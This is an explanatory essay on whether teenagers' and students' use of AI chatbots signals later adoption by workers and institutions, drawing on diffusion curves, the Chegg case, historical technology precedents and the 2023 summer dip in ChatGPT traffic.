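# Teenage and Student Use of AI as an Early Signal of Wider Adoption

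## What it means for a capability to spread, and for one group to signal it

In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that writes text and answers questions in ordinary language. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that around 10% of the world's adults had adopted it by July 2025. According to a passage of that study reproduced in *Asking, Doing, or Expressing?*, nearly half of all messages from adults came from users under 26.

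Teenagers and university students took up chatbots quickly, and observers disagree about what this means for wider adoption. The preview view is that students do early what workers and institutions do later. The special-case view is that schoolwork suits AI unusually well, so student use is weak evidence about other settings. The graduate-channel view is that students matter because they carry their AI habits into jobs.

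The disagreement matters for forecasting deployment-driven risks, whose size depends on how widely and in what ways people use AI, as well as on what models can do. If one group reliably adopts a new use first, the problems that come with it may also appear first in that group.

### From a model that can to an institution that depends

Capability diffusion is the spread of something an AI model can do, from the model's release to regular use by a population. It helps to split it into five stages:

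1. A model can do the task.
2. People have access to the model.
3. They try it on the task.
4. They use it for the task regularly.
5. Institutions depend on it, having rearranged their work or rules around it.

In an imaginary class of thirty, every pupil has free access to a chatbot that can write a passable history essay. Twenty-four have tried it on an essay, and nine use it for most of their essays. The school still sets and marks essays exactly as it did five years ago. One could truthfully report that AI has reached 100%, 80% or 30% of this class, or that it has not changed how the school works.

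Real classrooms show similar gaps. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which some students received ChatGPT accounts. Access raised the share using any generative AI by about 61 percentage points, so some students with accounts didn't use them, or some in the comparison group were using AI anyway. Students with accounts most often asked for explanations of concepts, but they also used ChatGPT to draft and edit text. A student can therefore use a chatbot every day and still write every essay without its help.

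The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make similar distinctions in *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay arguing that AI will change economies over decades, as electricity did. They separate invention (new methods), innovation (products that use them), adoption (the decision to use a product) and diffusion (the wider social process by which adoption rises). They insist on the distinction because "adoption is about software use, not availability." A company can quickly put a product online for everyone, but people will still need time to change how they work.

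Survey researchers usually measure adoption as the percentage of a group that uses AI at all within a stated period, such as ever, last week or daily. Intensity is how much those people use it. The two can differ widely. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) surveyed Americans aged 18 to 64 and found that 45% used generative AI as of late 2024. Among those with jobs, 27% had used it for work in the previous week and 10% had used it every workday. Yet AI assisted only between 1% and 7% of all work hours. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports from the same survey that by the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of employed adults used it at work weekly and 6.3% of work hours were assisted. If a student figure for "ever used" is compared with a worker figure for "used last week", students will appear to be years ahead because of the wording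 alone.

Capability is also a poor guide to use. Economists' "exposure scores" rate how much AI could affect each occupation or task. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these scores with the AI use workers reported. Depending on the score, exposure predicted between 5% and 53% of the variation in adoption across occupations. Clerical jobs scored high on exposure relative to their actual use, and the paper suggests that modest technical skills and rules on privacy and compliance may hold those workers back.

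The last stage is usually the slowest. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of factory electrification. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, electric power barely showed in productivity figures, because the gains came only once owners had redesigned whole factories around production lines. In slides that share the essay's title, Narayanan gives a measure for each stage: benchmarks for models, trials with professionals for products, surveys for early adoption, and economic indicators for the final adaptation. Student surveys therefore cover the middle of the process and offer little evidence about whether an institution has come to depend on AI.

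### The S-shaped curve, and three ways to be ahead

New technologies tend to spread slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as few non-users remain. The economist Zvi Griliches made the pattern famous with a study of hybrid seed corn in the United States. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted the logistic curve to adoption in different states and districts:

$$P(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-b(t - t_0)}}$$

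Here $P(t)$ is the share of the group using the technology at time $t$, $K$ is the ceiling that the share approaches, $b$ is the speed of adoption, and $t_0$ is the midpoint, the date at which the group reaches half its ceiling. Griliches (1960) later explained the speed for general readers in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*. When $b$ is 1, adoption takes four years to climb from 12% to 88%, and when $b$ is 0.5, it takes eight.

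Lead time is the time between one group reaching a given level of adoption and another group reaching the same level. Solving the formula for the date at which a group reaches level $p$ gives

$$t(p) = t_0 + \frac{1}{b}\ln\frac{p}{K - p}$$

and the lead time is this date for the later group minus the date for the earlier one. If both groups have the same speed and ceiling, the logarithms cancel. What remains is the gap between the two midpoints, and it is the same at every level. If speed or ceiling differs, the answer changes with the level one happens to pick.

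The table shows this calculation for made-up groups. Workers always have a speed of 1, and ceilings are 100% except in the last row. Each entry is how many years earlier students reach a level than workers do.

| What differs | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting date: students two years earlier | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Speed: students twice as fast, midpoints two years apart | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
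| Ceiling: students 90%, workers 60%, same speed and midpoint | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.4 | workers never arrive |

The last row is the easiest to misread, because both groups adopt on the same timetable but students level off at a higher share. Anyone who compared the dates when each group reached 30% would still find students about eight months ahead, and might wrongly expect workers to reach 70% later.

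All three differences appeared in the spread of hybrid corn. Parts of Iowa had 10% of their corn acreage in hybrids by 1936, while parts of Alabama and Georgia took until after 1948. Adoption also rose faster in Iowa once it began. Nearly all the acreage in most of the Corn Belt ended up in hybrids, but the dry western parts of Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota levelled off at roughly 30% to 60%. Iowa adopted early, but its experience would have been a poor basis for forecasting adoption in western Kansas.

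Griliches's explanations carry over to AI quite well. He attributed late starts largely to supply, because seed companies and experiment stations had to breed hybrids for each locality, and southern farmers had to wait for theirs. He attributed differences in speed and ceiling mostly to profit, since a farmer on high-yielding land gained more bushels by switching. The special-case view is in effect a version of this second explanation, in which schoolwork benefits more from AI than other work does, as high-yielding land benefited more from hybrids. Griliches also noticed that farmers tried hybrids before fully adopting them, with almost no farmer planting all his corn acreage with hybrids the first time.

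The curve describes adoption only as a function of time, which Griliches later called "essentially exogenous", so a good fit does not explain why anyone adopted. The ceiling can also move, and Griliches expected better hybrids to raise it. This is a bigger problem for AI than it was for corn, because AI models improve every few months. Some data also fit the curve poorly. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) fitted a logistic curve to nine yearly figures for companies' AI adoption between 2017 and 2025. It accounted for only 70% of the variation, a weak result for a smooth curve through so few points.

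### When one group's behaviour is a signal

The encyclopedia entry *Lagging, Leading, And Coincident Indicators* defines leading indicators as series that generally turn before the peaks and troughs of the business cycle, and coincident indicators as series that turn at about the same time. A stricter definition, more useful for forecasting, requires a leading indicator to move before the thing being forecast and to improve the forecast beyond what that thing's own past values allow. A coincident indicator moves at the same time as the thing being forecast, so it gives no advance warning.

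During a flu outbreak, infections in one group can signal what will happen in another. Christakis and Fowler (2010), in *Social Network Sensors for Early Detection of Contagious Outbreaks*, followed 744 Harvard undergraduates in the autumn of 2009. They chose 319 at random and recruited another 425 whom someone in the random group had named as a friend. People with many ties are more likely to be named as friends, so the friend group was closer to the centre of the social network, where an infection tends to arrive sooner. Measured by medical diagnoses, the friend group's S-curve ran 13.9 days ahead of the random group's. The difference was already statistically significant on day 16, which was 46 days before the estimated peak. Measured by the students' own reports of symptoms, the lead was only 3.2 days, so the lead time depended heavily on what the researchers counted.

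Student use of AI has to pass three tests before it can serve as a signal in this sense.

It must come earlier. Students have to reach a given level before workers do, on the same measure and over the same period.

An early signal must concern the same uses as the adoption it is meant to predict. A pupil who asks for an explanation of cell division and a nurse who has a chatbot summarise case notes both count as AI users, but the pupil's use is hardly a forecast of the nurse's. Usage records don't easily show whether uses match. More than 15% of the ChatGPT conversations that Bick and colleagues examined carried the label "Edit written materials or documents", yet only 2.4% of workers are in occupations whose standard task list includes that item. Most people edit as part of another task, such as drafting a contract, and the software that sorts the chats typically has no information about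 the user's occupation. The same economists found that experience with AI in one domain appears to promote use in others, so a mismatch of uses need not invalidate the signal. But that finding is about individuals who extend their own habits, so it supports the graduate-channel view more than the preview view.

Finally, student adoption must improve on a forecast made from the adult series alone. A forecaster would predict next quarter's worker adoption from past worker adoption, then add past student adoption and check whether the errors shrink on quarters not used to fit either version. (Economists call this kind of test Granger causality, though it establishes only that one series helps to predict another.) The test is hard to pass because worker adoption has been rising fairly steadily. Weekly use at work went from 28.2% to 39.2% in the seven quarters to mid-2026, about 1.6 points a quarter,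 and the student data would have to improve on a simple extension of that trend. The adult series should also exclude students. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) put adoption at 54.6% of Americans aged 18 to 64, a figure that includes university students. Part of any match between such a series and a student series would come from counting students in both.

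### One release, everybody at once

Even if students clearly take up AI before workers do, both groups may be reacting to the same product release, with students reacting faster. AI use need not have spread from students to workers.

Garcia-Herranz, Moro and colleagues (2014) studied this problem in *Using Friends as Sensors to Detect Global-Scale Contagious Outbreaks*, using data on 40 million Twitter users. A broadcast message is equally likely to reach everyone, whereas one that spreads from person to person tends to reach people at the center of the network first. Whether central people are ahead can therefore help distinguish the two. Among 32 widespread hashtags, the central group was ahead by 7.1 days on average. But its members also posted far more, 154 messages in six months against 55 in the comparison group, and people who post more tend to use any new hashtag earlier by chance.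 So the researchers shuffled the timestamps to estimate the lead that activity alone would produce. In a set of 24 hashtags that appeared and became popular during the study, the real lead was distinguishable from the shuffled ones for about 65% of them.

Students are in a similar position to those busy posters. A student with an assignment due every week has many more occasions to try a chatbot than a warehouse supervisor does, and would look like an early adopter even if neither group influenced the other.

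If a release changes AI use among students and workers at the same time, student use is a coincident indicator and gives no early warning. If students only react faster to each release, their use could still predict workers' use, but so could the release date, which is public. A fair forecasting test would therefore include release dates in the baseline as well. A habit that grew among students between releases and only later appeared at work would be more persuasive evidence for the preview view.

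### Young, or enrolled?

Researchers often pool students with young workers, partly because most survey samples contain too few people aged 18 to 22 for reliable analysis, as Pew Research Center notes. Pooling makes it hard to tell whether heavier use goes with being a student or simply with being young. Youth by itself does go with heavier use. In the survey of Korean workers in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), adoption was highest among people in their 20s and 30s and fell steadily with age. Younger students were also more likely to use Syntea, an AI learning assistant at a distance university. *Using AI-based Learning Assistants in Higher Education* (2026) reports that 63.7% of Generation Z students there used it, compared with 51.4% of Generation Y and 50.3% of Generation X. The younger students were also more likely to be in their first semesters, which may explain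 some of the gap.

A difference between under-30s and everyone else therefore doesn't show an effect of being a student. Showing that requires comparing students with non-students of the same age.

Birth year is a further complication. Pew Research Center's *Assessing the effects of generation using age-period-cohort analysis* distinguishes the effects of a person's stage of life (age), the date of the survey (period) and when the person was born (cohort). Any two of these determine the third, so a single survey cannot separate their effects. There is no long record of chatbot use comparable to the nearly 60 years of data Pew's analysts needed to conclude that lower marriage rates among young American adults were partly generational, while their lower rate of moving house was not.

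The three views depend on different explanations of students' heavy use. If it is due to their youth, today's students will use AI less as they get older. If it is due to their cohort, they will keep the habit at work, as the graduate-channel view requires. If it is due to being enrolled, it should drop when they leave university, which would fit the special-case view. The preview view requires older workers, at their current ages, to increase their use towards the students' level.

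Here, a teenager is someone aged 13 to 17, usually still at school. A student is anyone of any age enrolled at a college or university (Syntea's users were aged 16 to 75). A young worker is someone aged 18 to 29 who has a job and is not enrolled. Many people both study and work, and a clean comparison has to count them as a separate group.

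## The case that students show early what others will do

In a 2025 essay on students who cheat with chatbots, the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that "this is a preview of what will happen everywhere else as well." He argued that AI first replaces the most repetitive and least useful work, which is how he sees much of what schools assign, and will then spread to other work. *How Teens Use and View AI*, a Pew Research Center survey by McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), makes the weaker claim that teens are "often at the forefront of new technology" and that AI is no exception. Pew's claim is only that teens adopt early, and a forecast of wider adoption also needs Mowshowitz's claim that everyone else will follow.

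### Why students would get there first

The argument has five premises:

1. Students have many short writing and reasoning tasks, so they get many chances to try a chatbot.
2. The tools cost them nothing.
3. They spend their days among people with the same assignments, so a method that works gets around quickly.
4. They have no employer whose approval they need.
5. The same pressures reach other people later.

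A question about the Krebs cycle, a set of chemical reactions in cells, illustrates the first premise. Bill Hart-Davidson, an associate dean at Michigan State University, used it as an example in Gecker (2023), *College professors are in ‘full-on crisis mode’*. If a teacher asks for a three-sentence explanation of the cycle, ChatGPT will produce a perfectly good one. The student learns this within a minute and can try something harder the next week, while an accountant who wants to know whether a chatbot can help close the annual books gets only one real attempt a year.

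Price and peer influence can work together to spread a tool among students. In the spring of 2023, a student could pay Chegg roughly $20 a month for homework help or use ChatGPT for free. According to *Chegg's shares tumbled nearly 50%* (Prakash, 2023), analysts at the investment bank Jefferies feared that ChatGPT would become a "viral sensation around campus", as Chegg once had. This was a forecast, and the analysts had not measured how students learned of ChatGPT. But habits were already changing. The dean of libraries at Temple University told Gecker that use of library databases dropped notably that spring.

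On the fourth premise, teachers can forbid chatbots, but they aren't in the room when a student writes an essay at home. Large companies move more slowly than students. In Zahn (2026), *Why a new AI tool hammered some software stocks this week*, Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, says that companies with thousands of employees have built their processes around existing products and can't switch to an AI model overnight. Ives offered this as a reason to doubt that AI threatens established software firms, but someone who holds the preview view would see the same fact as a cause of delayed adoption.

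Most of the disagreement is about the fifth premise. Mowshowitz argues that schools grade the essay when they want the learning, so a tool that writes the essay breaks the connection between the two. Workplaces have many similar documents, such as cover letters, self-assessments and status reports that nobody reads closely. If he is right, the spread of AI should depend more on the task than on the user's age, and an engineer should use it for her self-assessment before she uses it for her drawings.

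Mowshowitz also expects AI's output to be more valuable outside school, where someone wants the result. That gives employers a reason, which teachers lack, to encourage AI use. It also gives them a reason for caution, because mistakes will hurt anyone who depends on the result.

### Chegg

Investors acted on this argument in May 2023, when Chegg published its first-quarter results. Chegg had begun as a textbook rental company and now sold online study help, with 5.1 million subscribers and a network of more than 150,000 experts. In remarks published with the results on 1 May, Chegg (2023) told investors that it had seen no effect from ChatGPT on new accounts early in the year. It added, in a sentence that made the news, that "since March we saw a significant spike in student interest in ChatGPT." The company believed this was slowing its growth in new customers.

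Chegg's revenue for the quarter was $187.6 million, 7% lower than a year earlier but above the company's own forecast, and existing subscribers were staying at high rates. But the outlook alarmed investors. Chegg would forecast only the next quarter, and its range of $175 million to $178 million was far below the $193.6 million that analysts had expected.

The next day Chegg's shares fell 48.4%, to $9.08. Publishers Weekly reported that shares in the educational publisher Pearson fell 14.6%, and that shares in the publishers Wiley and Scholastic also declined. Pearson protested that it was a fundamentally different company and made 80% of its profits outside higher education. Few of Chegg's customers had left yet, but investors expected customers to leave and sold their shares.

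Chegg lost more than half a million subscribers after ChatGPT's launch, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Sherwood News' *ChatGPT scrambled the Chegg* (2024). The company cut a fifth of its staff in November 2024 and another 388 jobs, about 45% of those remaining, in October 2025. EconoTimes' *Chegg Projects Fourth-Quarter Revenue of $38 Million to $40 Million* (2026) puts revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $46.5 million, down 40% in a year and about a quarter of the figure for early 2023. Revenue from academic services halved over that year, from $60.2 million to $30.0 million, while revenue from skills training fell only 6%. Dan Rosensweig, the chief executive, said AI had "hit our business hard."

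AI didn't cause all of this decline, though. Chegg's market value fell from $14 billion in February 2021 to $191 million in November 2024, and much of that fall came before ChatGPT existed. *Chegg, Inc*, a notice from the shareholder law firm Glancy Law, records a one-day drop of 48.8% on 2 November 2021, slightly bigger than the one in May 2023. Students were then returning to campus after the pandemic, and fewer had enrolled than Chegg expected.

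The two drops allow a rough calculation. Chegg's shares cost $62.76 just before the first and about $17.60 just before the second, after which they stood at $9.08. So about 84% of the dollar decline over those eighteen months had already happened before the company said that ChatGPT was hurting it. (Some investors may have sold in early 2023 because they saw the problem coming.)

The fall in Chegg's revenue since 2023 is better evidence, but it also has a second cause. Reuters' *Chegg to lay off 45% of workforce as AI disruption hits business* (2025) reports that the company blames both the "new realities of AI" and reduced traffic from Google. *Chegg’s CEO once said he’s the ‘poster child’ for AI shock* (Lutz, 2025) links the lost traffic to AI-generated answers in search results. Students who had never used a chatbot could therefore have stopped reaching Chegg because of a change to search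 that affected users of every age.

### Whether the losses reached other industries

If Chegg's losses were an early sign of wider change, similar losses should have followed at companies with older customers. Search Engine Journal, a trade publication about search rankings, treated Chegg as a warning to companies that depend on search traffic, sell information and have young customers. It suggested that online question-and-answer sites, encyclopedias and the gig economy could be next.

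Students' switch from Chegg to AI was an accurate early signal for question-and-answer sites. Stack Overflow, a forum where software developers help one another with coding problems, offers a product similar to Chegg's, but its users are largely working adults. The Economist's *What ChatGPT’s corporate victims have in common*, written after Chegg's job cuts of November 2024, reports that Stack Overflow's monthly traffic had halved in two years. Stack Overflow had dismissed about a third of its workforce during 2023.

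That is a comparable loss, but its timing fits poorly with the idea that students show early what others will do. Stack Overflow was cutting jobs in the same year that Chegg issued its warning. Programmers seem to have changed their habits at about the same time as students. If so, Chegg's trouble coincided with Stack Overflow's rather than preceding it.

The translation company RWS, another of the magazine's examples, suffered less. Its revenue fell 4% and its profits 16% in the six months to March 2024, partly because of a new European patent system.

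A closer match to May 2023 came in February 2026, after Anthropic released plug-ins that adapted Claude Cowork, an AI agent for office work, to fields such as law and marketing. Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026) reported that shares in Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, fell nearly 18% in a day. Shares in the online legal service LegalZoom fell more than 15%. Zahn notes that most affected companies recovered part of their losses the next day.

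Lawyers' suppliers followed students' suppliers by 33 months in share price, but they haven't followed them in sales. APA's *Thomson Reuters steigert Umsatz und hebt Jahresziele an* (2026) reports that Thomson Reuters' revenue rose 10% in the third quarter of 2026, to $1.83 billion, with double-digit growth in its products for lawyers, tax specialists and corporations. Profit fell from $423 million to $339 million, according to The Canadian Press' *Thomson Reuters reports Q3 profit down from year ago* (2026), but the company raised its sales forecast for the year, which it would not have done if its customers were leaving.

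Not every education company declined like Chegg. A chatbot can imitate a language tutor fairly well, yet 24/7 Wall St.'s *Duolingo Q3 2026* (2026) reports that the language-learning app Duolingo had 29% more daily users and 13.7% more revenue than a year before.

The Economist's explanation, which doesn't mention age, is that companies are most exposed to AI when mistakes matter little and an off-the-shelf chatbot can do the job with little adaptation. An invented fact in an undergraduate's history essay does little harm, and developers can usually spot faulty code before they release it, but an error in a contract can be expensive. This explains what has happened to Chegg, Stack Overflow and (so far) Thomson Reuters better than their customers' age does. It explains Duolingo less well, and the magazine credits that company's survival to inventive use of AI in its own product.

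Someone who thinks students show early what others will do can reply that lawyers will just follow later, since the risk of serious mistakes slows adoption without preventing it. That may be correct, but they need to give a date, because otherwise no run of good results at Thomson Reuters could count against their claim.

### Texting, Facebook and the office computer

Texting is also the best historical precedent for advocates of this view. Pew's *Cell Phones and American Adults* (Lenhart, 2010) found that teenagers who texted typically sent and received 50 messages a day, compared with 10 for adults who texted. Adults later caught up, at least in adoption. Pew's *U.S. Smartphone Use in 2015* (Smith et al.) found that 92% of smartphone owners aged 50 and over texted at least once during the study period.

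Social networking followed a similar path. Pew's *Social Media Usage* (Perrin, 2015) found that 12% of American adults under 30 used social networking sites in 2005, compared with 8% of those aged 30 to 49 and 2% of those 65 and over. Ten years later, the figures were 90%, 77% and 35%.

Facebook is a weaker precedent than it looks, however, because the company at first restricted who could join. It opened to Harvard students in February 2004, added other universities and then high schools, and admitted the general public only in September 2006. Students were ahead partly because most older people couldn't join, whereas OpenAI never restricted ChatGPT to students.

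Computers spread differently. The economist Alan Krueger (1993), in *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure*, used census surveys to measure who used a computer of any kind at work. The share of workers rose from about 25% in 1984 to 37% in 1989. In 1984 only about 8% of American households owned a computer, so for many adults the first one they used belonged to an employer. The youngest workers were behind:

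| Age of worker | Used a computer at work, 1984 | Used a computer at work, 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 to 24 | 20% | 29% |
| 25 to 39 | 29% | 42% |
| 40 to 54 | 24% | 39% |
| 55 to 65 | 17% | 26% |

Many children used computers at school in these years, but a forecaster who watched them play educational games would have learned little about computer use in payroll departments.

The spreadsheet is only a partial example. Dan Bricklin thought of VisiCalc, the first successful spreadsheet for personal computers, while he was a student at Harvard Business School, but students as a group were not the first to adopt it. After its release in 1979, it spread mainly because businesses wanted it for budgets and forecasts.

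Email reached many adults through their jobs too, though universities were also early users. Pew's *Email at Work* (Fallows, 2002) found that 62% of employed Americans had internet access at work and that nearly all of those used email there. Teenagers were by then moving away from it. In Pew's *Teens and Technology* (Lenhart, Madden and Hitlin, 2005), 46% of online teens said they most often wrote to friends by instant message, and 33% said email. The teenagers' preference was a fair guide to what offices would adopt, since workplace chat programs such as Slack became common about a decade later, but it was a poor guide to whether offices would stop using email.

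Snapchat, an app for sending photos that disappear, was released in 2011 and soon became popular with teenagers. Twelve years later, it was still much more popular with young adults than with older ones. Pew's *Americans' Social Media Use* (Gottfried, 2024) reports that 65% of adults under 30 used it, compared with 30% of those aged 30 to 49 and 4% of those 65 and over.

### Remembering only the successes

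People who say the young are always first tend to cite texting and Facebook. Few mention Yik Yak, an anonymous message board that spread quickly across American campuses after its launch in 2013 and shut down in 2017. A forecaster who relies on memory will therefore overestimate how often the things students adopt go on to spread.

Suppose young people take up 40 new products early, and 10 of these later spread to most adults. The true success rate is 25%. Now suppose that people remember 90% of the products that spread, because they still use them, and only 10% of those that faded. They will remember nine successes and three failures, and conclude that the young are right 75% of the time. In general, if $s$ is the true success rate, $a$ the chance of remembering a success and $b$ the chance of remembering a failure, the apparent rate is

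$$\frac{sa}{sa + (1-s)b}$$

which equals $s$ only when successes and failures are equally memorable (or when $s$ is 0 or 1). The numbers here are invented, and nobody should take 25% as an estimate. A fair count would start with a list of everything that teenagers and students had taken up by some past date, made without looking at what happened next, and then follow every item on it.

Young people did not lead the adoption of office computers, so this case doesn't lower the success rate of products that the young adopt early. But it shows that a technology can change most people's work without students adopting it first, and anyone who waited for a signal from students would have missed that change.

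People who think students preview wider adoption have a decent reply to the failed cases, which is that their claim is about practices, not brands. Snapchat's users stayed young, but in 2016 Instagram copied its "stories", posts that vanish after a day, and about half of American adults now use Instagram. This reply has some merit, but it also makes successes very easy to find after the fact, since almost any product has influenced some later one that older people use. A forecast is therefore useful only if it names the practice beforehand, as in "students have chatbots draft their essays, and within three years most office workers will have them draft reports".

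Advocates can also explain why young people didn't adopt office computers first. A basic IBM PC cost $1,565 in 1981, more than most teenagers could spend, and email required an institution with a network. Texting and Facebook needed neither an employer's money nor its permission, and neither do free chatbots. This suggests a narrower rule, that young people adopt a tool first when it is cheap and nobody has to approve it. The rule fits all of these cases, but that is to be expected because it was derived from them.

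Unlike Snapchat, AI has not remained mostly a young person's product, since many American workers already use it every week. It is less certain whether particular uses will spread from students to older adults in the same way. Under the narrower rule, students are not an early signal for some of the newest products. For example, an agent that works inside a law firm's files needs a budget and someone's approval, so lawyers will probably use it before most students can.

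## The case that schoolwork is unlike most work

On the special-case view, students took up AI quickly because most of their work requires little background information. A chatbot can draft a 1,000-word essay on why the Weimar Republic collapsed from the title alone. To help a hospital purchasing manager decide whether to renew a contract for surgical gloves, it would need the contract, two years of delivery records and the unwritten knowledge that the supplier always runs short in January. The view holds that most paid work is more like the manager's decision, so students are a poor guide to how other people will adopt AI.

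### What makes an assignment easy to hand over

Assignments are self-contained, since the question includes nearly everything the student needs to know about what the answer must do. They draw on public knowledge that textbooks and websites have covered many times. The student needs no company data, so there is nothing confidential to upload. A mistake loses the student a few marks. Often nobody wants the essay for its own sake, because the teacher will mark it and hand it back, and the student wants only the grade.

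Some homework is easier to give to a chatbot than other homework. FutureEd describes a study in which Sina Rismanchian, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, worked with researchers at the publisher McGraw Hill on records from ALEKS, an online maths platform. To isolate the effect of AI, they compared word problems, which students can paste straight into a chatbot, with graphing problems, which require students to upload a screenshot and then redraw the chatbot's graph with the platform's own tools. The comparison is useful only if these small extra steps put some students off. If they do, the much greater work of assembling a hospital's delivery records should put off many more managers.

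The need for data and the cost of errors are matters of degree, however. Handing a task to AI is worthwhile when

$$s > k + pL$$

where $s$ is the number of hours AI saves, $k$ is the time it takes to supply the background and check the result, $p$ is the chance that a serious mistake gets through, and $L$ is the number of hours the mistake would cost. Suppose AI saves both people three hours. The student spends half an hour on checking and runs a 20% risk of a mistake that costs two hours, so the right-hand side is 0.9 hours. The manager spends two hours on documents and checking and runs a 5% risk of a mistake that costs 100 hours, which makes seven. The student should use AI and the manager shouldn't. But if better models cut the manager's risk to 0.5%, the total falls to 2.5 hours, and the manager should use it too.

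Advocates of the preview view can reply that serious mistakes only delay adoption among lawyers, as these invented numbers illustrate. Software that can read a hospital's files would also shorten the delay there, by reducing $k$. The student's indifference to the finished essay is a more lasting difference, because no improvement in the models will make a hospital stop caring whether it has gloves.

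### Organisations change more slowly than people

Narayanan and Kapoor's Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives a further reason to expect a long delay. They note that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, reportedly scored in the top 10% on the US bar exam. They think this reveals very little about its ability to practise law, because the exam rewards recalling and applying memorised information. Law students must pass such exams, so a model that does well on them is useful to students immediately. Clients need other things from a lawyer, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the legal tasks that are hardest to evaluate are also the ones whose automation would change the profession most.

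Staff carry much of an organisation's knowledge in their heads, so each sector, and sometimes each company, has to find out for itself how to use AI well. While organisations learn, privacy worries and regulations limit what they can share with AI companies.

Caution is also often sensible at work, where a wrong answer can do more harm than losing a student a mark. The health-records company Epic developed a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and it seemed accurate in the company's own tests. In hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly been detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

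In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor separate two parts of diffusion. The first is learning a tool and changing habits, which they consider slow but fairly predictable. The second is structural, organisational or legal change, which often requires many people to act together and is much harder to predict. Their example is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology. Students mostly need only the first. If workers need both, there may be no stable lead time to estimate, because student data can't be used to predict how long a hospital or a regulator will take to change.

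Many schools have also been slow to adapt to AI, just as Narayanan and Kapoor expect of other institutions. BFI's *AI Diffusion Gaps* (2026), a University of Chicago research brief on work by the economists Christopher Campos and John Singleton, reports that generative AI reached 90% of American schools within three years. The brief distinguishes this spread from integration, meaning the policies, training and guidance that determine whether AI helps or harms learning. Schools with more disadvantaged students lag on integration, as do charter and private schools.

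The slowness of organisations is a good reason to doubt that student use predicts when institutions will come to depend on AI, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it predicts what individual workers will do. An employee at home can paste an awkward email into a chatbot as freely as a student can, without waiting for the organisation to approve it.

### The summer of 2023

In June 2023, traffic to ChatGPT's website fell for the first time since its launch. The web analytics firm Similarweb estimated the drop at 9.7% worldwide and 10.3% in the United States (Pastis, 2023, *ChatGPT suddenly 'isn't booming anymore,' Google A.I. researcher says*). Unique visitors fell 5.7%. App downloads fell about 38% in a month, according to *Did the Demand for ChatGPT Plunge Because Students Left for Summer Break?*, which cites the data firm Sensor Tower.

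François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, attributed ChatGPT's decline to the summer holidays. He compared Google searches for ChatGPT with searches for the video game Minecraft. During term, searches for Minecraft rose at weekends and those for ChatGPT fell, while the reverse happened on weekdays. From 2 June this pattern disappeared, with Minecraft searches staying high and ChatGPT searches drifting down. The data scientist Sam Gilbert sorted popular American searches containing "chatgpt" by subject and found that homework was the second most common, behind job applications.

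Chollet concluded more broadly that ChatGPT's adoption was "now stagnating". He told Pastis that apps for work and school dip in summer only once they are mature, because rapid growth hides the seasonal dip. Even Facebook, which began as an app for college students, had kept growing through the holidays. Chollet worked for a competitor, which had released its own chatbot that March. Mark Shmulik, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, said in Business Insider's *School's out for summer* (2023) that a decline due to schoolchildren would be "a real yellow-red flag on the size of the prize", since it implied a narrower audience and fewer uses.

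Chollet's reasoning about growth was sound. Suppose students account for 30% of a product's traffic and use it 40% less in June, which cuts total traffic by 12%. If the product is otherwise growing by 2% a month, traffic falls by about 10%. If it is growing by 20%, traffic rises by about 6%, which hides the drop in student use. ChatGPT's growth had slowed. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in their guide that it reached 100 million users in about two months, but had apparently only doubled that a year later.

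Students were probably not the main cause of the fall, though. Similarweb's *ChatGPT Starts to Bounce Back in US as School Year Resumes* put the declines in US visits at 10% in May, 15% in June and 4% in July, or about 27% in total. Over those months, the share of users aged 18 to 24 fell from almost 30% to just under 27%. If each age group's share of visits matches its share of users, visits from 18-to-24-year-olds fell by about a third and visits from older people by almost a quarter. Older people would then account for about three-fifths of the decline. If only the younger group had cut back, its share would have dropped to around 5%. Similarweb doesn't track minors, so some of the decline attributed here to older people may have come from schoolchildren, but it is unlikely that all of it did.

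David Carr, an analyst at Similarweb, had offered another explanation in July: the novelty had worn off. Traffic to Character.AI, a site where people chat with imitations of famous or fictional characters, had also fallen in June. Similarweb later found that the share of that site's users aged 18 to 24 held up well over the summer, at close to 60%. Both explanations were probably partly right. Many people of all ages had tried chatbots and lost interest, and ChatGPT had also lost traffic from students doing homework.

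American traffic to ChatGPT stopped falling in August and grew in September, when classes resumed. Mezha.Media took this as confirmation that students were behind the decline, and repeated the worry that such a seasonal pattern meant ChatGPT had few uses in real life.

ChatGPT's audience is too large to be a narrow one. It had 700 million weekly users by mid-2025, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* reports that the count reached 900 million in February 2026 and passed 1.2 billion by December, with more than 100 million paying users. OpenAI had aimed to reach a billion by the end of 2025 but was still just short in late July 2026, according to Hess (2026) in *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*.

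Shmulik mistakenly treated a fact about current users as a fact about future ones. A seasonal dip shows who has adopted the product so far, but the logistic curve's ceiling, $K$, depends on people who haven't started using it. A product whose first heavy users are students has a small market only if nobody else finds a use for it.

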